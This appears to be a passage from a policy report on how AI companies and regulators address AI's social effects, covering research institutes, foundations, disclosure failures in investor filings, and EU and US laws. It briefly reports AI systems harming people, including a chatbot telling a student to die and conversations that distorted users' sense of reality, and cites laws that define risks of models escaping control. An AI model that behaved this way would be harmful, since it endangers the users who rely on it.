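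Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the paper that distinguished direct from social alignment, was among the first to join. He studies how AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI. Her job is to connect the economic research to model training, which gives the economists a way to reach the people who build Claude.

Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's agenda on 7 May. It covers AI's spread through the economy, threats and resilience, the effects of AI in everyday use, and AI's role in research. Several of its questions are relevant to the cases above. Anthropic asks how people will become experts if AI does the junior work. Unusually for a company that earns more the faster its product spreads, it also asks whether AI companies, with governments, could control how fast AI spreads through each industry, much as central banks adjust interest rates.

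A week after the launch, Anthropic published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI. It has also released a report on how Canadians use Claude, based on the Anthropic Economic Index, and a review of worker retraining written with David Roodman, an independent researcher. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to a dataset for outside researchers. Much of this work describes how people use AI and what they think of it, rather than how it affects their jobs or friendships.

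The Institute has some influence over training and product releases. Societal Impacts uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour and to design new tests. Anthropic also says the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and gives the example of cyber-threat research that informed Project Glasswing. But neither the launch announcement nor the agenda gives the Institute the power to delay a product or requires executives to respond to its findings.

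The Institute's work also goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says that the trustees advise on AI's societal impacts and that Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve, will contribute to its economic research as a trustee. This may be the Institute's best way to influence the company, because executives have reason to listen to people who choose directors. However, people can move from overseeing the company to working for it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was a trustee when Bernanke joined, is to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer.

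A separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck handles lobbying, so the researchers do not have to argue the company's case. The separation is incomplete, because Anthropic's $200 million research fund will test proposals from the economic policy framework the company published in June. Anthropic also takes part in politics directly, for example by donating to the advocacy group Public First Action.

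### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is further from the product teams but has more formal power. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under commitments to Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee's independence depends heavily on a few people.

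The OpenAI Foundation's two main financial commitments overlap. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. Some of that money counts towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, which has no published deadline. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) that in September OpenAI itself separately pledged $1 billion for cyberdefence. Under that pledge, OpenAI offers AI tools, training and technical help, first to operators of essential services in the United States.

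Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he recalls that OpenAI's early staff believed that making AI benefit society depended primarily on solving technical alignment. He still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing laboratories.

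This is close to the argument for adaptation in the first section, and it carries some weight because it comes from a founder of a company that trains models. It also serves OpenAI's interests, because it leaves much of the remaining work to others.

The resilience programme has four areas:

- **Biology:** detecting outbreaks early and improving protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments.
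- **Cybersecurity:** protecting important organisations that cannot afford strong defences.
- **Model safety:** independent testing and further research on alignment.
- **Young people:** independent research on how AI affects their learning, development and relationships.

Only the work on young people is mainly about social effects under the test in the first section. The biology programme is mostly about misuse, and the model safety work is about faulty or uncontrolled models. The cybersecurity work is partly about misuse, but it could also help the software maintainers whom AI has overloaded with accurate reports.

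The OpenAI Foundation handles AI's effects on jobs separately. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced an initial $250 million to measure AI's economic effects, support workers through disruption and test ways of sharing the gains, such as public wealth funds. The Foundation is also advertising for someone to lead its own economics group, in a posting titled *Head of Econ Lab*.

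The Foundation has moved faster on health and community grants than on resilience and jobs.

| Programme | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Life sciences | $100 million in grants announced in April, mainly for Alzheimer's disease, and more than $125 million for health data in September |
| Communities | $50 million from the 2025 fund and $50 million from the 2026 fund, both awarded |
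| Resilience | More than $130 million in grants in preparation by the middle of the year; no list of recipients among the latest announcements |
| Jobs | $250 million committed; no list of recipients among the latest announcements |

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) is the source for the health data grants, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026) are the sources for the community figures. The latest round of community grants gave 163 non-profits an average of about $307,000 each. Recipients may spend the money as they like, so a local newsroom could use it to hire a reporter. An earlier grant to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism pays to train local journalists to use AI. The training may save them time, but it does not replace the readers they lose to AI answers.

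### Work that stays inside OpenAI

OpenAI's product policy staff help set the rules and defaults for ChatGPT, including the protections for teenagers described earlier. They are closer to daily product decisions than the Foundation is. Outsiders can read the rules, but they can't see how the company settles disagreements between these staff and the people responsible for growth.

OpenAI also has an economic research team, which brings in university economists part-time to lead their own projects. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The company files these grants under "Global Affairs", the same heading as its public policy agenda. Research this close to a company's political work can still be sound, but readers have more reason to ask who chose the research questions.

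An in-house team can also disappear in a reorganisation. OpenAI once had an AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. When its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, the company disbanded the team and spread its staff among other groups, Fortune (2024) reported. The economists moved under a new chief economist. The Foundation is a separate legal body and the Anthropic Institute is not, so the Foundation is safer from such decisions.

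### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind employs social scientists and ethicists, some of whom helped write the three-layer scheme for evaluating harms described in the first section. A company council reviews models before release. Google's main charitable arm, Google.org, is separate from DeepMind.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets internal rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. Its researchers have studied 200,000 conversations with the Copilot assistant to see which jobs involve tasks that AI can do. In 2025 the company promised schools and non-profits more than $4 billion over five years, partly in its own AI and cloud services, through its Microsoft Elevate programme.

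Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to groups building generative AI. That brought them closer to the designers but left them without a leader whose main job was to raise objections.

The leading companies also pay for some research jointly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The fund supports research on making models safe and evaluating them, so it may not cover a study of graduate hiring.

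### Data, publication, products and money

The economist in the opening example would face different limits at each of these organisations.

| Unit | Sees internal usage data? | May publish unwelcome findings? | Can change or delay a product? | Can spend money outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute | Yes | Anthropic promises candid reports; who can block one is not public | Can influence Claude; any power to delay it is not public | The company funds outside research; the Institute's say over grants is not public |
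| OpenAI economic research | Yes | Has published some; the approval rules are not public | Not public | Works with outside economists; its grant budget is not public |
| OpenAI product policy | Yes, to enforce rules; how much is not public | Not public | Helps set rules and defaults; any power to delay a launch is not public | Not public |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not public | Funds independent research; publication terms are not public | Its safety committee can halt a release | Yes |
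| Google DeepMind | Yes, for example in the Sierra Leone trial | After company review | A company council reviews models | Through Google.org |
| Microsoft | Yes, for example Copilot conversations | Has published some | The Office of Responsible AI can restrict sensitive uses | Through Microsoft Elevate |
| Meta | Yes | Former staff and court filings dispute this | Internal reviews can change products | Has funded outside research |

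The economists who could spot a fall in graduate hiring have no known power to delay a product. The Foundation's committee has that power, but its job is safety and security, so it would probably hesitate to stop a release on the grounds that accountancy firms might hire fewer trainees.

Some critics think that people who guard a company's mission can have too much power. In Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried compares OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board kept control of the social mission after Unilever bought the company. Fried objects that the board's members could do great damage to Unilever, which could not easily remove them. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value in the months after boycotts began in July 2021, although other things also move share prices. The comparison is a reason to define narrowly when a mission board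 may stop a product and to require the board to publish its reasons. It is a weaker objection to letting researchers publish, because executives still make the decision after reading a report.

### Departures and disputed research

The most direct complaint about research independence concerns OpenAI. In 2025 four people told WIRED that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at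 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. That aim is reasonable and compatible with publishing bad news. A wider scope doesn't answer the complaint, because a team can study more subjects and still hold back some results.

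These reports all go back to one article based on anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm each other. OpenAI has also published awkward results, including some of those on loneliness and study mode described earlier, but its report on study mode omitted the usage figures it had planned to publish.

Staff have left Anthropic with warnings too. CNN (2026) quotes the former head of its Safeguards Research team, Mrinank Sharma, who wrote that "the world is in peril". In his letter, he described pressure to set aside what matters most, but he did not accuse Anthropic of blocking research. Shortly before he left, the company published a study he led of 1.5 million Claude conversations. About one in 1,300 showed a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, but in another of its studies that winter, programmers who learned a new tool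 with AI scored 50% on a test, compared with 67% for those who learned without it.

No Anthropic economist seems to have made a public complaint comparable to Cunningham's. This is only modest evidence of independence, because the Institute is less than a year old and outsiders cannot see what a company decides not to publish. Hitzig, who now works at the Institute, had left OpenAI the month before over advertising in ChatGPT, and CNN also quotes her warning. Researchers who can move to a competitor have some protection, but the records stay with their former employer.

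Older companies have had similar disputes. In 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Court filings made public in 2025 allege that Meta dropped a study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week became less depressed and less lonely. Meta says the study's method was flawed. That may be true, but other researchers can't judge the method unless Meta publishes it.

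### For and against research inside the company

In-house researchers have the best data because they can work with the company's customer records. They can also see changes within days, whereas a survey or official dataset may take months to show them. If a pattern looks worrying, researchers can talk to the designers before the product reaches everyone. In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company runs its research and business teams separately so that it can be open about bad news.

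The main argument against in-house work is that the company decides which results the public sees. Suppose it carries out ten sound studies that find benefits and ten that find harm. If it publishes nine of the favourable studies and four of the unfavourable ones, 69% of the published studies will be favourable, even though every one is accurate. Managers can cause this just by asking for one more check on unwelcome results, and researchers who own shares in the company may not push hard for publication.

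A company could reduce this bias by registering each study publicly before seeing the results. Journalists could then ask what had happened to any that weren't published. Registration would not help with studies nobody dared to propose, so outside researchers also need access to the data. Meta tried a version of this for the 2020 US election. It gave academics the final say over their papers, but its own staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

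OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access for technical safety work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's November 2026 pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. OpenAI could offer economists and psychologists similar terms.

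Even after the research is published, nobody has a duty to act on it. The economist might show that companies that use AI heavily hire fewer graduates, and the AI company could still change nothing. Executives should at least have to reply in writing within a fixed time and say what they will change. They would often have good reasons for changing nothing, such as when another supplier would take the business, but governments would then know that the remedy was up to them.

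### Money from the companies that cause the effect

Both companies plan to give away far more than they have so far. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the June valuation of $965 billion, 5% would be worth about $48 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, it could spend $1.9 billion, enough to put about 69,000 people a year through a programme that costs as much as Year Up.

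AI companies profit from the change AI brings, so it seems fair that they give money to help cover its costs. They can also act without waiting for a legislature and finance experiments that a government might find too risky. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites proposals for guaranteed jobs, new kinds of unemployment insurance and a "fire drill" that rapidly expands training across a whole state.

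Linking the money to the company's shares also helps the fund grow if AI becomes more profitable, which may be when displaced workers most need it. If Anthropic's value rose from $100 to $150 and the board added the extra 2%, for example, the fund's stake would more than double, from $5 to $10.50. But AI could also displace workers while a competitor takes Anthropic's customers, and the fund would then shrink as the harm grew. Its managers would also have a financial reason to dislike any rule that reduced Anthropic's profits.

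Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, makes a more basic objection in Gamboa's article. She argues that AI companies cannot define their own altruistic duties, because "the fox can't guard the henhouse". A donor chooses which harms to spend money on and may prefer the ones that do not embarrass it. Economists may also hesitate to criticise a possible funder. Anthropic plans to give most of its research money in grants of $5–30 million, so the whole $200 million might support seven to 40 projects. It will not directly fund anything below $1 million, because it found many small grants hard to manage. This minimum favours large institutions over individual critics.

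Some gifts also promote the donor's product. Anthropic is spending $150 million on Claude Corps, which places 1,000 fellows with non-profits for a year. The fellows are trained to use Claude, and at least 400 host organisations also get $10,000 and free Claude credits. The host may gain a lot, but it may also become a Claude customer when the credits run out. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants avoid this problem by letting recipients use any company's tools, or none.

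Who controls the fund matters more than the size of the gift. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but this does not restrict the company's other money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed who will oversee the fund or receive support. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity for flexibility. Anthropic could answer much of DeVaan's objection by giving the shares away irrevocably and letting people it does not appoint choose the recipients.

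## What public bodies can reach, and what companies disclose

An AI company can keep an unfavorable study private, but any company whose shares trade in the United States must describe its risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that protects investors. It may face legal claims if the description misleads them. These filings are one of the few public records in which companies have to write about what could go wrong with their AI.

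Some kinds of harm hardly ever appear in companies' filings to investors. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. In one filing before these events and one after, Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors about the type of risk in the chatbot case but not the type the news outlets faced. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this pattern is.

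### Material to whom?

A company has to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the shares, a standard called financial materiality. Its defenders expect harm to other people to reach the filings eventually, because it comes back to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Under impact materiality, a company would disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it any money. Double materiality requires both kinds of disclosure. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards use it, but none of their ten topics specifically concerns AI.

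Suppose AI summaries cost a country's newspapers $1 billion a year in lost visits, and no law entitles the newspapers to compensation. The search company loses nothing, so it can leave the damage out of its filings under financial materiality, but it would have to report the damage under double materiality. If a regulator ordered the company to pay the newspapers that amount each year, investors might start to care, though even that might not be material for a very large company.

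### What the filings left out

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's next regular filing mentioned that type of risk or if the company reported the incident itself.

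Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. Filings disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws. They did so for only 2% (four of 169) of what the study calls social system harms, which are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power.

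Companies have become more open about AI in general. The undisclosed share of all incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has been 96% since 2024. Chance does not explain the gap. Companies warned in advance of 1% of social system harms, compared with 29% when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents.

The paper's explanation is that nobody can hold the company to account for damage to public debate, because the damage falls on everyone and so rarely gives any one person a claim. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain to a regulator, claim compensation or leave the service, and each of these has consequences for the company. This explanation fits the results, but the study examined only what companies disclosed, and some may have faced consequences that they left out.

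The data has other limits. The databases depend on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. Two Claude models did most of the coding, although the main one agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would bring it under the same disclosure rules as the companies in the study.

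The 2% figure is for social system harms, which include disinformation, often a form of misuse, but exclude lost jobs and reliance on chatbots. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 55–64% of incidents involving employment or overreliance. They disclosed the risk more often where AI had devalued people's creative or economic work, perhaps because copyright owners can sue. The study may understate how much the filings miss, because an incident database records events and leaves out slow changes that newspapers don't report, such as an accountancy firm hiring six graduates instead of ten.

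More disclosure might reduce harm. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But after an incident involving an AI risk they had already disclosed, companies usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything new about the risk. The improvements that Allmendinger and colleagues list came from outside pressure. For example, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They therefore call for double materiality or for public authorities that can turn such harm into a cost for the company.

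### Laws that cover harm in aggregate

Few of the main laws on AI companies were written for harm that builds up from many outputs that are each acceptable on their own. The table compares six of these laws.

| Law | Does it cover harm that arises only in aggregate? | Who must act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | In part | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
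| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, in certain areas | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | No | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
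| Illinois's SB 315 | Almost certainly not | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, if it injures consumers | Most businesses | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 for each breach of it |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million under the Digital Services Act and $300 million under the AI Act. A single violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue.

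Narrower laws, such as the American laws on AI companions and Britain's competition rules for Google, address some effects more directly. The proposed rules on reporting layoffs would only measure an effect.

### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that a whole system, not just one bank, breaks down. The AI Act uses it for a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model. Such an impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to "society as a whole". Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious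 incidents to the authorities.

The word "specific" excludes much of the aggregate harm that the reference to society as a whole seems to cover. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than older ones do. Lost learning would probably not qualify, because a pupil can copy ten equations from an old model as easily as from a new one. A fall in graduate hiring might qualify, because it is clearly an effect on a market and a more capable model can take over more of a junior's work.

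Even then, a provider might not look for it. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can presume they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires providers to consider whether there are others, including risks to society as a whole. Hacker and colleagues doubt this requirement will have much effect, since the Code concentrates on the four named risks.

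They would separate two questions that the Act combines: what counts as a systemic risk, and which companies must deal with it. Lawmakers could still exempt small developers to save them the expense, without implying that only the newest models can harm society. That seems right, since the harm from sexual "nudification" images, for instance, came partly from models that were never among the most advanced.

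### Risk assessments for large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to social effects, although it is older than the AI Act and its drafters mainly had social media in mind. Very large platforms and search engines must assess the risks that arise from the design and use of their services, and then reduce them. The law lists four areas:

- the spread of illegal content
- fundamental rights, including the freedom and pluralism of the media
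- public debate, elections and public security
- public health, gender-based violence, and the wellbeing of users and children, including behavioural addiction.

A platform's duty to assess risks under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not depend on finding a faulty output or on how advanced the AI is. So Google should consider how its AI summaries affect news publishers, and a social network that offers an AI companion should consider how long teenagers spend with it. If a company builds a model into such a service and assesses the risks under the DSA, it is presumed to have met its duties under the AI Act too, unless the assessment leaves out a significant risk.

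Effects on jobs fit poorly into the four areas, and services with fewer than 45 million EU users have no such duty. The DSA also does not define systemic risk. Each platform writes the first assessment of its own effects, and regulators then have to argue over whether it was good enough. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to data. These breaches are much easier to prove than a failure to reduce a risk to society.

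Restricted access to data is still an important obstacle. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers whom a regulator has approved request a very large platform's internal data to study systemic risks. They do not need the company's voluntary cooperation, unlike the outside academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 US election. No comparable right covers an AI company's records of which businesses use its models.

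### American laws on the most advanced models

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

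If an AI product cost each of 200 million people $10, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold. The loss still would not count, because there was no single incident and the product did none of the listed things. A job that a firm never advertises would not count either, because it is not property damage.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These protections would not help an economist whose employer held back a study of graduate hiring. California's older whistleblower law covers other staff who report illegal conduct, but withholding a study is usually legal.

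New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text begins its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as California's. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A slow fall in hiring or newspaper income has no single moment from which to count the 24 hours.

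The RAISE Act may be easier to adapt than the other two laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. The office could ask for more detail about catastrophic risks, but it probably could not extend the law to loneliness or jobs without new legislation.

Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which closely tracks the definitions in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

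The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, because it makes companies disclose their safety plans without letting the state decide which models or outputs are good. But an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own plan, so a company whose plan covers only catastrophes could pass every audit while its product made people lonelier. Legislators wrote all three laws to deal with catastrophes. Narrow laws are easier to enforce, but nobody should expect these to deal with social effects as well.

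### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer-protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These requests suggest that it is more interested in faulty products and broken promises than in aggregate effects.

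The FTC's powers could go further. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial. The product that costs 200 million people $10 each might therefore break this law, even though it falls outside SB 53.

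However, the injury has to fall on consumers, which includes a teenager who uses a companion app but not a graduate whom an accountancy firm does not hire. The FTC would also have to link the injury to a particular company's practice, which is difficult when people use several chatbots. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, so the immediate risk to the company is small.

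The FTC can also order companies to hand over information for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. This may be its most useful power for addressing social effects, because the best evidence is often in company records.

### Public bodies that study and fund

Some public bodies work on AI's social effects without the power to punish companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, best known for testing advanced models, has a programme on societal resilience. According to the position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the programme studies how people and organisations use AI, including whether many AI agents could destabilise financial markets. Companies may cooperate more readily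 with an institute that cannot fine them, but the institute also depends on that cooperation.

The institute has offered seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects that protect social systems, with a total budget of up to £4 million. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), compares the resilience funding it found with private investment in generative AI, which was $33.9 billion in 2024. According to the report, resilience funding is low because everyone benefits a little from a more resilient society, so no single organisation has much reason to pay for it. Governments can change this with tax credits, promises to buy useful products, or liability rules that make developers bear more of the cost of harm.

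Bengio and colleagues group resilience measures by function. For the labour market, governments could monitor occupations at risk, support people with unemployment insurance while they change jobs, retrain those who have lost work, and offer lifelong education. They judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested", with little concrete evidence that most measures work against harm from AI.

That judgement is fair for AI-specific measures, such as tools that detect synthetic content, but a little too pessimistic about measures aimed at social effects. Researchers had run randomised trials of job training long before ChatGPT, and they have since begun to test AI tutors and breaks from chatbots. Nobody has tested whether such measures work across a whole country.

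### Who the public thinks should act

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked 960 Americans in 2025 who should address the potential harms of generative AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) sorts the written answers, many of which named more than one group.

| Who should address the harms | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 48.9% |
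| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Several groups working together | 29.5% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

Many respondents thought AI companies were best placed to act because "they built it", but wanted governments to make sure the companies acted. Few mentioned researchers or auditors, whom most people rarely hear about.

About 93% of the respondents used generative AI, and all of them had signed up to take paid online surveys, so they were not typical Americans. They had also just read a short story about a chatbot, and in many of these stories the chatbot gave wrong advice or someone misused it. People who had just read about a nut allergy and a bad recipe would naturally turn to the company that made the chatbot, but they might answer differently about newspaper closures. Even so, some called on governments to offset job losses with job training or a universal basic income.

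### One responsible body or many?

One company's chatbot can affect homework, hiring, friendships and newspaper income. A different public body usually deals with each, and none sees all the company's records. A single AI regulator could demand the records once and hire specialists that a school inspectorate could not afford. Voters would also know which body was responsible if nothing was done.

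Public bodies and companies can also miss effects that span their separate responsibilities. Hacker and colleagues warn that an AI provider may test a model for dangerous capabilities while a platform checks the content it carries, and neither examines what happens when the platform spreads the model's errors to millions of people. Bengio and colleagues give an example from outside AI. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

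Most of the remedies, though, lie in areas an AI regulator would not control. It could not change how schools mark essays, lower payroll taxes for trainees or hire youth workers. Britain's competition authority could make Google offer publishers an opt-out because it already understood the search market and had power over it. A new regulator would need years to learn as much about every field, and might concentrate on models because its specialists would know them best.

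Goemans and colleagues say that nobody can predict the combined effects of mass deployment by examining a model. How much harm follows depends partly on the rules in each sector and on society's resilience. They also warn that licensing AI companies could protect established firms from competition. The warning is more credible because most of them work at one of those firms, Google DeepMind. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson argues that individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and every level of government can add to resilience, as they did in civil defence. He is mainly concerned with accidents and disruption, but the point applies at least as well to schools and employers.

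Finance offers a way to combine the two approaches. After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The board leaves the supervision of individual banks to other authorities and sends them recommendations. They must either act on these or explain why they have not.

A similar board for AI could link AI companies' usage records to official statistics on jobs or schooling and send its findings to the relevant regulator or ministry, which would have to reply in public. The board would need a legal right to the data, since companies would have little reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. Its job would also be harder than its financial counterpart's, because researchers still disagree about how to measure loneliness, whereas economists broadly agree on how to measure a bank's debts.
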